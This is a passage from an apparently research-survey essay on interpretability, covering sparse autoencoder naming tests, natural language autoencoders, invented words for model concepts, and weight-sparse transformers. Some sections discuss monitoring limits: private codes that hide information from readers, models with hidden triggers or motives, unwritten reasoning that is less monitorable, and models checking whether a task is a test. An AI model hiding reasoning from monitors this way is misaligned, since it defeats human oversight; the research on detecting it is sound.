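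The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a perpendicular component 0.6 times its length, and training can set the direction of that component freely. In both decoder baselines, the encoder trained freely and could learn which texts should activate each unit.

The standard naming test is based only on when a unit is active. On that test, the dictionary that stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88 and the trained one scored 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of units scored above 0.7. Random activity patterns therefore lower the scores, but nearly random directions barely affect them.

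*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia models with those for versions whose weights were random. In many settings, the two got similar scores for naming and reconstruction. This is probably because even a random network preserves information about which tokens are present, so an autoencoder can find units for particular words or groups of words. These units have good names even though the network has learned nothing from text.

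Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. That is reasonable, because the experiments show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that the units are the model's own features. They don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

### How accurately people can name a unit

No one can name a million units by hand, so a language model usually does it. *Qwen-Scope* describes two ways to match units with meanings. One starts from a concept, such as classical Chinese, and looks for units that are more active in texts with that concept than in texts without it. The other starts from a unit, collects the texts that activate it most and asks a language model what they have in common.

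To score the names, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 units and gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated each unit most strongly, from which it wrote a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to classify 100 new passages, half of which activated the unit. The score is the share of passages classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Fully trained dictionaries averaged 0.90. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores of 0.84 to 0.88 for Qwen3-8B dictionaries.

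A description of a rare unit can score 0.90 even if most of the passages that fit it don't activate the unit. Suppose a unit is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description correctly classifies 90 percent of the passages that activate it and 90 percent of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the description would fit 90 of the 100 that activate the unit, but also 9,990 that don't. Fewer than 1 percent of the passages that fit the description would activate the unit. The score doesn't reflect this because half of the passages in the test activate the unit.

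The other half of the passages are random, so few of them are near misses. They would rarely include another use of "stop", and so would rarely show that "stop" is too broad a name for the "don't stop" unit. Real errors may therefore be less common than the calculation suggests, but they will occur in the cases where the distinction matters. Gao and colleagues recommend checking precision, the share of passages matching a description that activate the unit, as well as recall, the share of activating passages that match the description. They described units by short word patterns instead of sentences because precision then took little compute to measure. One unit's patterns had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.56, so they missed almost half of the unit's activity.

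Reconstruction can improve without making units much harder to name. McDougall and colleagues found that splicing an autoencoder into Gemma 3 1B degraded the model less when the dictionary was larger or more units were active at once, while naming scores changed little. Units that were active more often were slightly harder to describe.

### How a wrong name brings back leakage

Leakage in a concept bottleneck happens when training adds information to a unit that already has a label. A sparse autoencoder's units are learned first and labeled afterwards, and the label may never have fitted. Either kind of mismatch misleads someone who reads the label about what the unit encodes.

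Let C indicate whether a unit's description applies to the text, and let z be the unit's score. The label is true in the strict sense only if I(z; X | C) = 0, the same condition as for a chosen concept. A naming test does not check this condition. It treats a unit as either active or inactive, so it ignores any information in the size of the score, even though later layers receive the exact score.

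A partial name can mislead because the unit also represents other things, or because it stays inactive in cases the name covers. The unit for Einstein also pointed towards electricity and capital Es, so an operator who strengthens it may strengthen those too. For the second problem, suppose a dictionary has units for "animal" and "dog". If the direction for "dog" already includes the information about animals that the model needs, the sparsity rule favours switching the "animal" unit off whenever a dog appears, and someone watching that unit would miss every dog. Researchers call this feature absorption, and He and colleagues suggest it as one reason why their larger dictionaries sometimes worked less well on attention outputs.

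These errors are easier to repair than leakage in a trained concept layer, since researchers can change a name without retraining anything. But an accurate name may be too long to be useful on a monitoring screen, such as "animals, except the common ones that have their own unit". And if a unit mixes two unrelated things, no short name will be right, and researchers have to change the dictionary itself.

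### Hybrids

Several methods combine a learned dictionary with a concept bottleneck. They differ in whether the model adapts to the dictionary and in who supplies the concepts.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) proposed codebook features, which make the dictionary part of the model. The method replaces the activity in each layer with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, then fine-tunes the model with this restriction in place. Each entry in the list is either used or not, so it can't carry extra information in the decimals of a score, as a soft concept unit can. The combination of entries can still carry information that none of their names describe. In the paper's tests, small language models lost only a modest amount of performance, which is encouraging because later layers received only these sums from the restricted parts. The entries had no labels during training, though,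 so people had to work out afterwards what each one meant.

*Discover-then-Name*, by Rao and colleagues (2024), builds a bottleneck for classifying images. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in the same space, and names each unit after the word closest to the unit's direction. A linear classifier then labels images from the unit scores. Naming units this way takes little work and avoids writing a separate list of concepts for each task. But some word is always the closest, even if it describes the unit poorly. The method also depends on CLIP's shared space, and an ordinary language model has no such space for its hidden states.

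Concept-bottleneck sparse autoencoders, which appeared in 2025 for image models, combine learned units with human-chosen ones. They drop learned units that are hard to interpret or have little effect when changed, and add units for concepts the user lists. The added units are useful because a learned dictionary may have no unit for something an operator needs to watch, but they need labels and can leak like any others.

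Steerling-8B is close to this last design, except that Guide Labs trained the language model and its units together.

### Chosen and learned vocabularies compared

| | Chosen concepts | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Capability cost | Unknown for a large language model limited to named concepts | 0.08 to 0.24 nats in recent tests on one layer of small and medium models |
| Coverage | Whatever someone thought to list | 67 to 88 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction in those tests |
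| Truth of labels | Training can tie units to labels, but also makes them leak | Names come from samples of text and can be partly or wholly wrong |
| Stability | The list stays the same across runs and models | Roughly 30 to 70 percent of units recur with a new seed |
| Control | A unit for each listed concept, though it may not respond well | Only for concepts that happen to have a usable unit |

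The learned dictionary has better evidence on capability, because researchers have deleted its error term and measured how much capability the model lost. Guide Labs has reported no such test of Steerling-8B's named concepts alone. But most dictionaries in these tests were trained after the language model, so the model had no chance to adapt to them. A model trained with a dictionary from the start might lose less, as the results with codebook features suggest.

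A learned dictionary also covers more of what people fail to anticipate, and can have units for line lengths, last digits or British spelling. But the coverage figure in the table overstates how much people can interpret, because it includes units with poor names or none. Counting only accurately named units would give a lower figure and a fairer comparison with a chosen list.

Chosen concepts have an advantage over a learned dictionary when people know what they want to check. An operator can define "medical advice", collect examples and test the unit against them, and the definition will still apply to next year's model. With a dictionary, someone has to look for the relevant units again after each new training run, and may find none or a dozen narrow ones.

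The practical difference is smaller for control. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that kept slipping into Chinese while answering in English. The team found a strongly active unit for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. He et al. similarly steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. Steerling-8B's units also allow this kind of control. The nearly random dictionary scored as well as the trained one on the editing test, so here too, successful steering is weak evidence that a unit's label is correct.

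A direct comparison would put both vocabularies at the same layer of the same model, allow the same number of active units, delete whatever neither could reconstruct, and score the names by the same test. None of the language-model studies above did this.

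## Vocabularies that can grow: sentences and new words

Open-ended language doesn't depend on a fixed list of concepts, which could be incomplete. For example, anyone can write "painting instructions in British spelling, about 40 characters into the line" without first checking whether a list has entries for those concepts.

English can, in a trivial sense, describe any hidden state completely, because it can express numbers. A text could list all 4,096 entries, starting with "the first entry is 0.31, the second is −1.20", but it would explain nothing. The objection to open-ended language is therefore that a description short enough to read, using words in their ordinary sense, may not capture the distinctions a model uses.

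### Rebuilding a hidden state from a description

The fullest test so far is Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which replaces the dictionary units of a sparse autoencoder with English text. The researchers tested the method mostly on Anthropic's own models, but they also released versions for open models, which outsiders have since examined.

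The method uses three copies of a language model. One is the model under study, which stays frozen. Another, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a word's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it. The last copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and outputs a guess ĥ at the original hidden state h. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

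The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a series of discrete word choices. It writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the team first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to this style.

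The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the hidden states after training on the summaries. Joint training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent for three Claude models, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, variance explained rose from 38 to 71 percent in a day and a half on 16 processors.

A natural language autoencoder describes a trained model's hidden states in text, but the model still uses the original hidden states, so a poor description doesn't affect its predictions. To make the text a bottleneck, researchers would have to replace the hidden states with their reconstructions at every token, as they do with sparse autoencoders. At about 500 tokens per description, a 2,000-token reply would need a million tokens of description.

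Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing a single hidden state. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and rebuilt the hidden state from it. Replacing the original hidden state with this reconstruction changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning, but not in Opus 4.6. To change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, they had to take the difference between the reconstructions from the new and old descriptions and add it to the original hidden state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

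### What the missing part shows

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed descriptions to two or three sentences, the variance explained fell substantially. The missing 20 to 40 percent therefore depends partly on the length of the descriptions, which is one reason not to read it as the share of the hidden state for which English has no words.

A rough calculation shows how a description's length could limit the result. Suppose the missing part is spread evenly over n independent directions and follows a normal distribution in each. Halving it then takes at least n/2 bits of information, or 500 bits for 1,000 directions. Text on which a language model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token carries about 3.2 bits per token, so even a perfect writer would need about 160 more tokens to halve the missing part, and another 160 to halve it again. Longer descriptions would keep reducing the missing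 part, but each added token would remove less of it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest three other reasons why useful information might not appear in a description. The information may be absent from the hidden state, training may not reward mentioning it, or the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet. Their work, also connected to Anthropic, used the open model Qwen3-8B. Early in training, descriptions became better at naming a plausible technique behind the model's answer to a maths problem, but later they became worse, although the reconstructions kept improving.

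Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its own information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to state it, even though other techniques can find it. That would be a limit of the verbaliser, and people might still have a simple phrase for the trigger.

A high score is weak evidence too. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description, and it explained 64 percent of the variance. A description could therefore get much of the score by quoting recent words, without revealing what the model did with them. Their standard verbaliser mostly didn't quote the text, since the longest run of words it shared with the text averaged 2.8 tokens.

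Better evidence that sentences can cover unanticipated distinctions comes from what people have learned by reading them. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text itself. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its hidden states mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led Anthropic to training examples where someone had translated the question but not the reply.

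Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a harder test in which software agents had to find the hidden motive of a model the company had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, agents with these descriptions succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

### Invented details

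The descriptions often contain false claims about the text. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, of a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

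Two independent studies of released verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B suggest why better reconstruction doesn't remove these errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to choose between two descriptions of a hidden state. The reconstructor selected the verbaliser's description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it selected the original only 60 percent of the time (95 percent interval: 47 to 73).

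Changing one claim in this way increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. But Denamganaï's test assumes that the verbaliser's original claims were true. Where the original claim was invented, neither version was true, which would push the result towards 50 percent.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 of a verbaliser's specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28 percent of the time. Dividing by that rate still gives only 7 or 8 percent. Probes recovered specific facts from the hidden states much less accurately than the general topic, so the verbaliser had probably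 filled in details that weren't there.

When Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, but mainly because they became vaguer. For example, "Korean language club" became an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the reward only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

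All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, but claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify a hidden state without describing its role. Suppose a model is working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model gets to Austin. A reconstructor that recovers only Texas would give both descriptions the same score. This criticism of the score is right, though interventions such as the rabbit edit can supply some of the missing evidence about the state's role.

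### Private codes

A verbaliser and reconstructor that train together can also give words new meanings, so sentences can leak information just as concept units can. In the painting example, the verbaliser could write "a cheerful tone" for British instructions and "a friendly tone" for American ones. The reconstructor would learn which hidden states go with each phrase, and the score would rise. But a reader would be misled about the tone and wouldn't learn that the phrases indicate the spelling.

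Some of Anthropic's early runs, which skipped the training on summaries, drifted into garbled text while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their later versions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. Denamganaï got a similar result when another model reworded the descriptions. The median rewording did 2.1 percent as much damage as using another conversation's description, although 5 percent of rewordings did more than a quarter as much. Shuffling the individual words did 15 percent as much damage, but word order matters in ordinary English too.

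Rewording the verbaliser's text can reveal a code that depends on exact words, but not one that depends on which claims the verbaliser makes. For example, "a cheerful tone" and "a friendly tone" still differ in meaning when translated into French, so the code that uses them to convey spelling would survive translation.

Dingeto found codes of this second kind in small artificial worlds, where every text came from a template and its true content was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Dingeto exposed these statements by using a second reconstructor trained without the pair's descriptions. Only 8 to 23 percent of the coded statements affected its reconstruction, compared with 53 to 89 percent for the original reconstructor, while true statements kept their influence. Dingeto attributes the errors of the released Qwen verbaliser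 to missing details instead, so the evidence for such codes is limited to toy models. It would still be sensible to require this test for larger models.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that simple probes can read chosen content from its hidden states. With this training, no codes appeared in the artificial worlds. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of the verbaliser's stated words that were in the text rose from 6 to 44 percent. But someone has to choose the content, so the vocabulary is again a fixed list. Keeping 64 words readable added about 0.01 nats to the loss, too little to distinguish from zero, while keeping 512 readable added 0.14 to 0.20. Each of the model's hidden states has only 768 numbers, so a larger model might have room for more words.

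### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, and propose inventing words for machine concepts, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". A good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. New words also help researchers avoid assuming too much, since researchers who call a unit "sentiment" may overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

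The title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper claims more than their argument supports. They accept that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, though it might be long and cumbersome. They argue that long descriptions are hard to use and combine, whereas a short word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is an argument about efficiency, but efficiency matters when a description has a length limit, because a word that replaces a 50-token phrase leaves room for other information.

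Researchers can create a new word for a model by adding one embedding to its vocabulary and training only that embedding. They put the word in prompts alongside pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the embedding until the word makes the preferred kind more likely. They trained one such word to stand for variety. When Gemma was repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20 percent of the time. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

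That word is used to teach a model a human concept. Another was meant to do the reverse and capture what Gemma rates as a good response. Gemma gave its responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely good" ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not good" ones. The researchers saw that the first kind used effusive language and the second included refusals, which is a small step toward understanding how Gemma judges quality.

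### Asking a model what its new word means

The follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple properties of answers in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers then asked the model for synonyms, and put it through a questionnaire about each word, which a stronger model condensed into a definition. To test these, they put the synonym or definition into the prompt in place of the new word. The score is

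(result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

so 100 percent means that the answers showed the property as strongly as the training examples did.

| Property of the answer | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
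| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions worked surprisingly well, given that the model never trained on descriptions of the words. But a definition can produce the right behaviour without giving the right meaning. The definition for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Gibberish isn't what people mean by a wrong answer, but it scores highly as one, which may be why the definition outscored the word itself.

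Some synonyms made little sense to people, such as "lack", which Gemma suggested for the one-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. The name fits for now, but people can easily learn what "lack" does in a prompt.

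The researchers also trained a word for a harder concept, responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent of the time with a prompt containing five examples. The researchers then trained words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, and tried all three words together. The combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. For short answers with many numbers, examples did slightly better, 0.57 against 0.55, so the new words' advantage came mainly from the probability concept, which is the hardest of the three to recognise by reading.

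### Words that only a model can apply

People can define "more probable under Gemini", and it shouldn't be excluded from a human vocabulary just because hardly anyone could judge it by looking at two answers. People can't see radioactivity either, but "radioactive" is a useful word because Geiger counters can detect radioactivity and physics connects it to other things people know. People can similarly check which answer is more probable by running Gemini.

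A new word doesn't help people understand a model if only the model can apply it and people have no other way to check it. If each of Steerling-8B's unnamed units were given an invented word, the vocabulary could be called complete, but people would understand the units no better than before. A private code between a verbaliser and a reconstructor has the same defect, because the reader hasn't learned what its words mean.

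Such a word can still enter a human vocabulary if people learn to use it from examples, as the grandmasters may have done with some of AlphaZero's ideas. Until then, it is a label for something in the model and not a concept that people have. The experiments with new words tested whether models respond to them, so they don't show whether people could learn to apply the words.

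## Whether a frontier model that is interpretable by design could compete

A model is interpretable by design if its developers train it from the start in a way that guarantees a stated kind of explanation will hold. People mean different things when they ask whether such a model could compete. The strictest standard is equal loss at equal compute. A looser one is matching the usefulness of today's frontier models some months or years from now. The loosest is being good enough for work where people insist on explanations, such as lending or medicine, even if a stronger opaque model exists.

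A capability cost can be restated as a delay. If a design needs m times the compute for the same capability, and the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the design lags by

delay = ln m / ln g years

With g = 4, chosen here for illustration, a design that needs 1.8 times the compute is about five months behind, and one that needs 100 times as much is more than three years behind. Both figures assume that the developer can spend as much as everyone else and that m doesn't change as models grow.

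### Readable outputs, units and connections

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, surveys the stages at which concepts can enter a language model: the training objective, the architecture, the generation of text, or an analysis after training. Changing the objective takes comparatively few resources but leaves the architecture opaque. Building concepts into the architecture makes them directly editable but requires a more invasive change. Shani reports no new experiments and notes that no shared benchmark compares designs across these stages. Any comparison of their drawbacks therefore has to use numbers from different tests.

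Architectures also differ in how much of the computation they make readable. Only the last step of Steerling-8B is readable, and the rest is an ordinary network. A more ambitious design would have readable units in every layer, so that people could tell what each unit responds to. The most ambitious would also have readable connections between units, so that people could follow the computation from the input to the answer.

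Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, make the last step readable with word senses instead of concepts. Each word has 16 learned vectors that stay the same in every context. A transformer reads the text and sets the weight of each vector, and the model adds them up:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_l α_ijl s_l(x_j)

Here s_l(x_j) is sense l of the word at position j, and α_ijl is its weight in the prediction at position i. The logits are linear in o_i, so a given sense favours the same next words wherever it occurs. Hewitt and colleagues traced some gender bias to one sense vector and suppressed that vector in all contexts at once. But people have to work out what each sense means after training, and the transformer that sets the weights is as opaque as any other. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which is a modest increase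 in size, but both models are tiny by current standards.

Specialised experts could make the computation inside a model's layers easier to read. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. Many large models already use this design to save compute, so making the experts readable might need little extra compute. But ordinary experts tend to handle a mix of unrelated subjects. Monet, a 2024 design by Jungwoo Park and colleagues, has 262,144 experts in each layer so that each can specialise, and it builds them from shared parts to keep the model small. Switching off the experts for one subject removed knowledge of that subject with little effect on the rest. The largest Monet model had about 4 billion parameters. Knowing which experts handled a token also doesn't explain why the router chose them or what attention contributed.

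Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a July 2026 method for a coarser kind of specialisation. The method confines dual-use knowledge, which people can use for good or harm, to modules that an operator can switch off. This lets the operator control what the model knows but doesn't make the modules' contents readable.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI have made the most thorough attempt at readable connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

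The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when they froze every other part of the model at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

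The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another tells single from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These steps make up the whole computation for the task.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. The model measures the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting a failure that no one had yet observed is better evidence for an explanation than the naming scores that researchers use for dictionary units.

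A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, a far larger share than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Some of this extra compute may be avoidable, since the current training method leaves many neurons dead. But sparse networks use hardware inefficiently because their zeros are scattered through the weight matrices, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to approach the efficiency of dense networks. They conclude that training a frontier model this way is infeasible. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

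They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At the same penalty of 100 to 1,000 times the compute, a weight-sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Training methods have improved since GPT-3's release in 2020, which would lower that figure, but the total could still be close to the training compute of a recent frontier model.

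A more encouraging result is that when the team made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret. But the circuits still get complicated quickly. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task beforehand. The team also says that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, people could understand every connection in such a model without understanding the model as a whole.

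The team also has a use for sparse models that doesn't require them to compete with dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' hidden states at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, on a different task, had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged model only on text that involves deception or refusal, which would need much less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

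| Design | What people can read | Reported or assumed cost | Delay if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer before the output head | What each concept adds to a logit | Not stated; 1.3 to 3.2 times the compute if the offset is 0.05 to 0.2 nats | 2 to 10 months |
| Backpack | What each word sense adds to a logit | 1.4 times the parameters, in a very small model | Unknown |
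| Narrow experts | Which expert handled a token | Apparently small, up to about 4 billion parameters | Unknown |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Units and connections, on simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 3 to 5 years, if the penalty stays the same |

The more a design makes readable, the more it seems to cost, although the narrow experts may turn out to be an exception.

### From Steerling-8B to frontier compute

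Of these designs, only the concept layer has a published scaling analysis that its developers use to argue for using it in frontier models. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 6,600 times as many. The largest runs since then have probably used more.

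Madsen and colleagues describe their scaling experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. The small models with a concept layer cover a factor of 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B extends the range much further, but it has no counterpart without a concept layer. Guide Labs trained models both with and without the layer only between 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten. Training Grok 4 took 5 million times the compute at the top of that range.

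Over that distance, a tiny error in an exponent matters. In the left-to-right models, loss falls with an exponent that is 0.010 steeper with the concept layer than without it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias in their smallest models. If this bias accounts for exactly 0.010, the ratio between the two losses stays constant as compute grows. If it accounts for 0.015, the ratio grows by a factor of

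(5 × 10⁶)^0.005 ≈ 1.08

by the time compute reaches the level of Grok 4. Ignoring irreducible loss, making up 8 percent takes about 3.6 times the compute. If the bias accounts for only 0.005, the model with concepts gains by the same factor. Nobody has measured the bias, and the 90 percent intervals for the two exponents are themselves 0.002 or 0.003 wide on each side. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a growing penalty from a shrinking one.

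The architecture is a better reason for optimism than the curves. The output head always receives the full hidden state, so the layer can hurt performance only by steering training towards hidden states that suit the concepts. There is no obvious reason for that effect to grow with model size. This design seems unlikely to carry a large penalty at frontier scale, partly because it constrains the model so little.

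A frontier-scale model could also accommodate a much longer list of concepts. The named part of the layer has about 2dn parameters, where d is the size of the hidden state and n is the number of concepts. Steerling-8B has 276 million of these parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has hidden states of 16,384 numbers, so a list of a million concepts would add about 33 billion parameters, or 8 percent.

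Labelling would also take relatively little compute. By the usual estimates, a model takes 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. Labelling Steerling-8B's text with a 0.6-billion-parameter model therefore added 2 or 3 percent to the training compute. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the same share would be enough to run a labelling model with about 30 billion parameters, which should make fewer mistakes. Checking a million concepts by hand would be much harder, given that Guide Labs had people judge only 100.

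### Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and agents

These scaling experiments measured how well models predict web text. After training a model to predict text, frontier developers also train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, often writing thousands of tokens of reasoning and operating software, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. None of the seven benchmarks for Steerling-8B tests this kind of work.

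The concept layer probably wouldn't prevent a model from learning it, since the output head loses no information. The labels are more likely to become inaccurate, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and the Guide Labs test of teacher forcing showed that good results don't require accurate labels. A developer could keep training with the concept loss by labelling the model's own transcripts. But Atlas came from web pages, code, mathematics and academic prose, and may lack entries for what agents do, such as checking whether a task is a test.

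Length is another problem. At up to 32 named concepts per token, an attempt of 20,000 tokens produces as many as 640,000 named contributions, so people would need software to summarise them. Each sum also explains only one token, given the text before it. If a model writes "wait", reconsiders and reaches a different answer, the sum for "wait" shows which concepts favoured that word, but not whether the answer depended on it.

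Most interpretability methods implicitly study a single pass through the network, which researchers at Google DeepMind call a general weakness. Reasoning models choose each token partly at random and then build on it, which allows much longer chains of computation and makes causes hard to trace. One remedy is to regenerate the reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the model answers correctly. This works equally well on an opaque model, so it gives developers no reason to build one that is interpretable by design.

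A stronger reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Readable hidden states become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative. But unwritten reasoning takes place in the layers that an output-layer design leaves opaque, so a concept layer might show that a model is about to write something deceptive without showing the reasoning that led to it.

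The DeepMind researchers also think it likely that models will eventually reason in vectors instead of words, because a vector can hold much more information than a token. A concept layer could sit between reasoning steps. Without a residual term, the model would lose every distinction the concepts missed at each step, and the losses could build up over a long chain. Adding a residual term could let the model keep its reasoning in the part that nobody has named. Results from an output layer are a poor guide to either case.

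### Uses that demand explanations

Some users might accept a weaker model in exchange for an explanation, but the explanation has to answer their question. Madsen and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation with Steerling-8B, which can identify the concepts behind an output, the input tokens that mattered, and similar passages in its training data.

To score an input token, the method moves in small steps from a masked token's embedding to the real token's embedding, adding up how the output's logit responds. Steerling-8B was trained on masked tokens throughout, so it already has a way to represent missing information at the starting point. This is an advantage over ordinary left-to-right models, which have no equivalent.

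Steerling-8B's link to its training data is weaker. A separate model encoded the training text, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's hidden states into that encoding so software can retrieve the nearest passages. Guide Labs describes the result as a proxy for influence and does not claim that the passages caused the output.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to assess loan applications, and an applicant asks why the letter reads "declined". The concept list might include debt and irregular income, and the input scores might be highest for a sentence about a missed payment. This could be enough for a first reply, but a regulator couldn't use it to find out how the model weighed the missed payment against ten years of steady work, because that weighing happened in the opaque layers.

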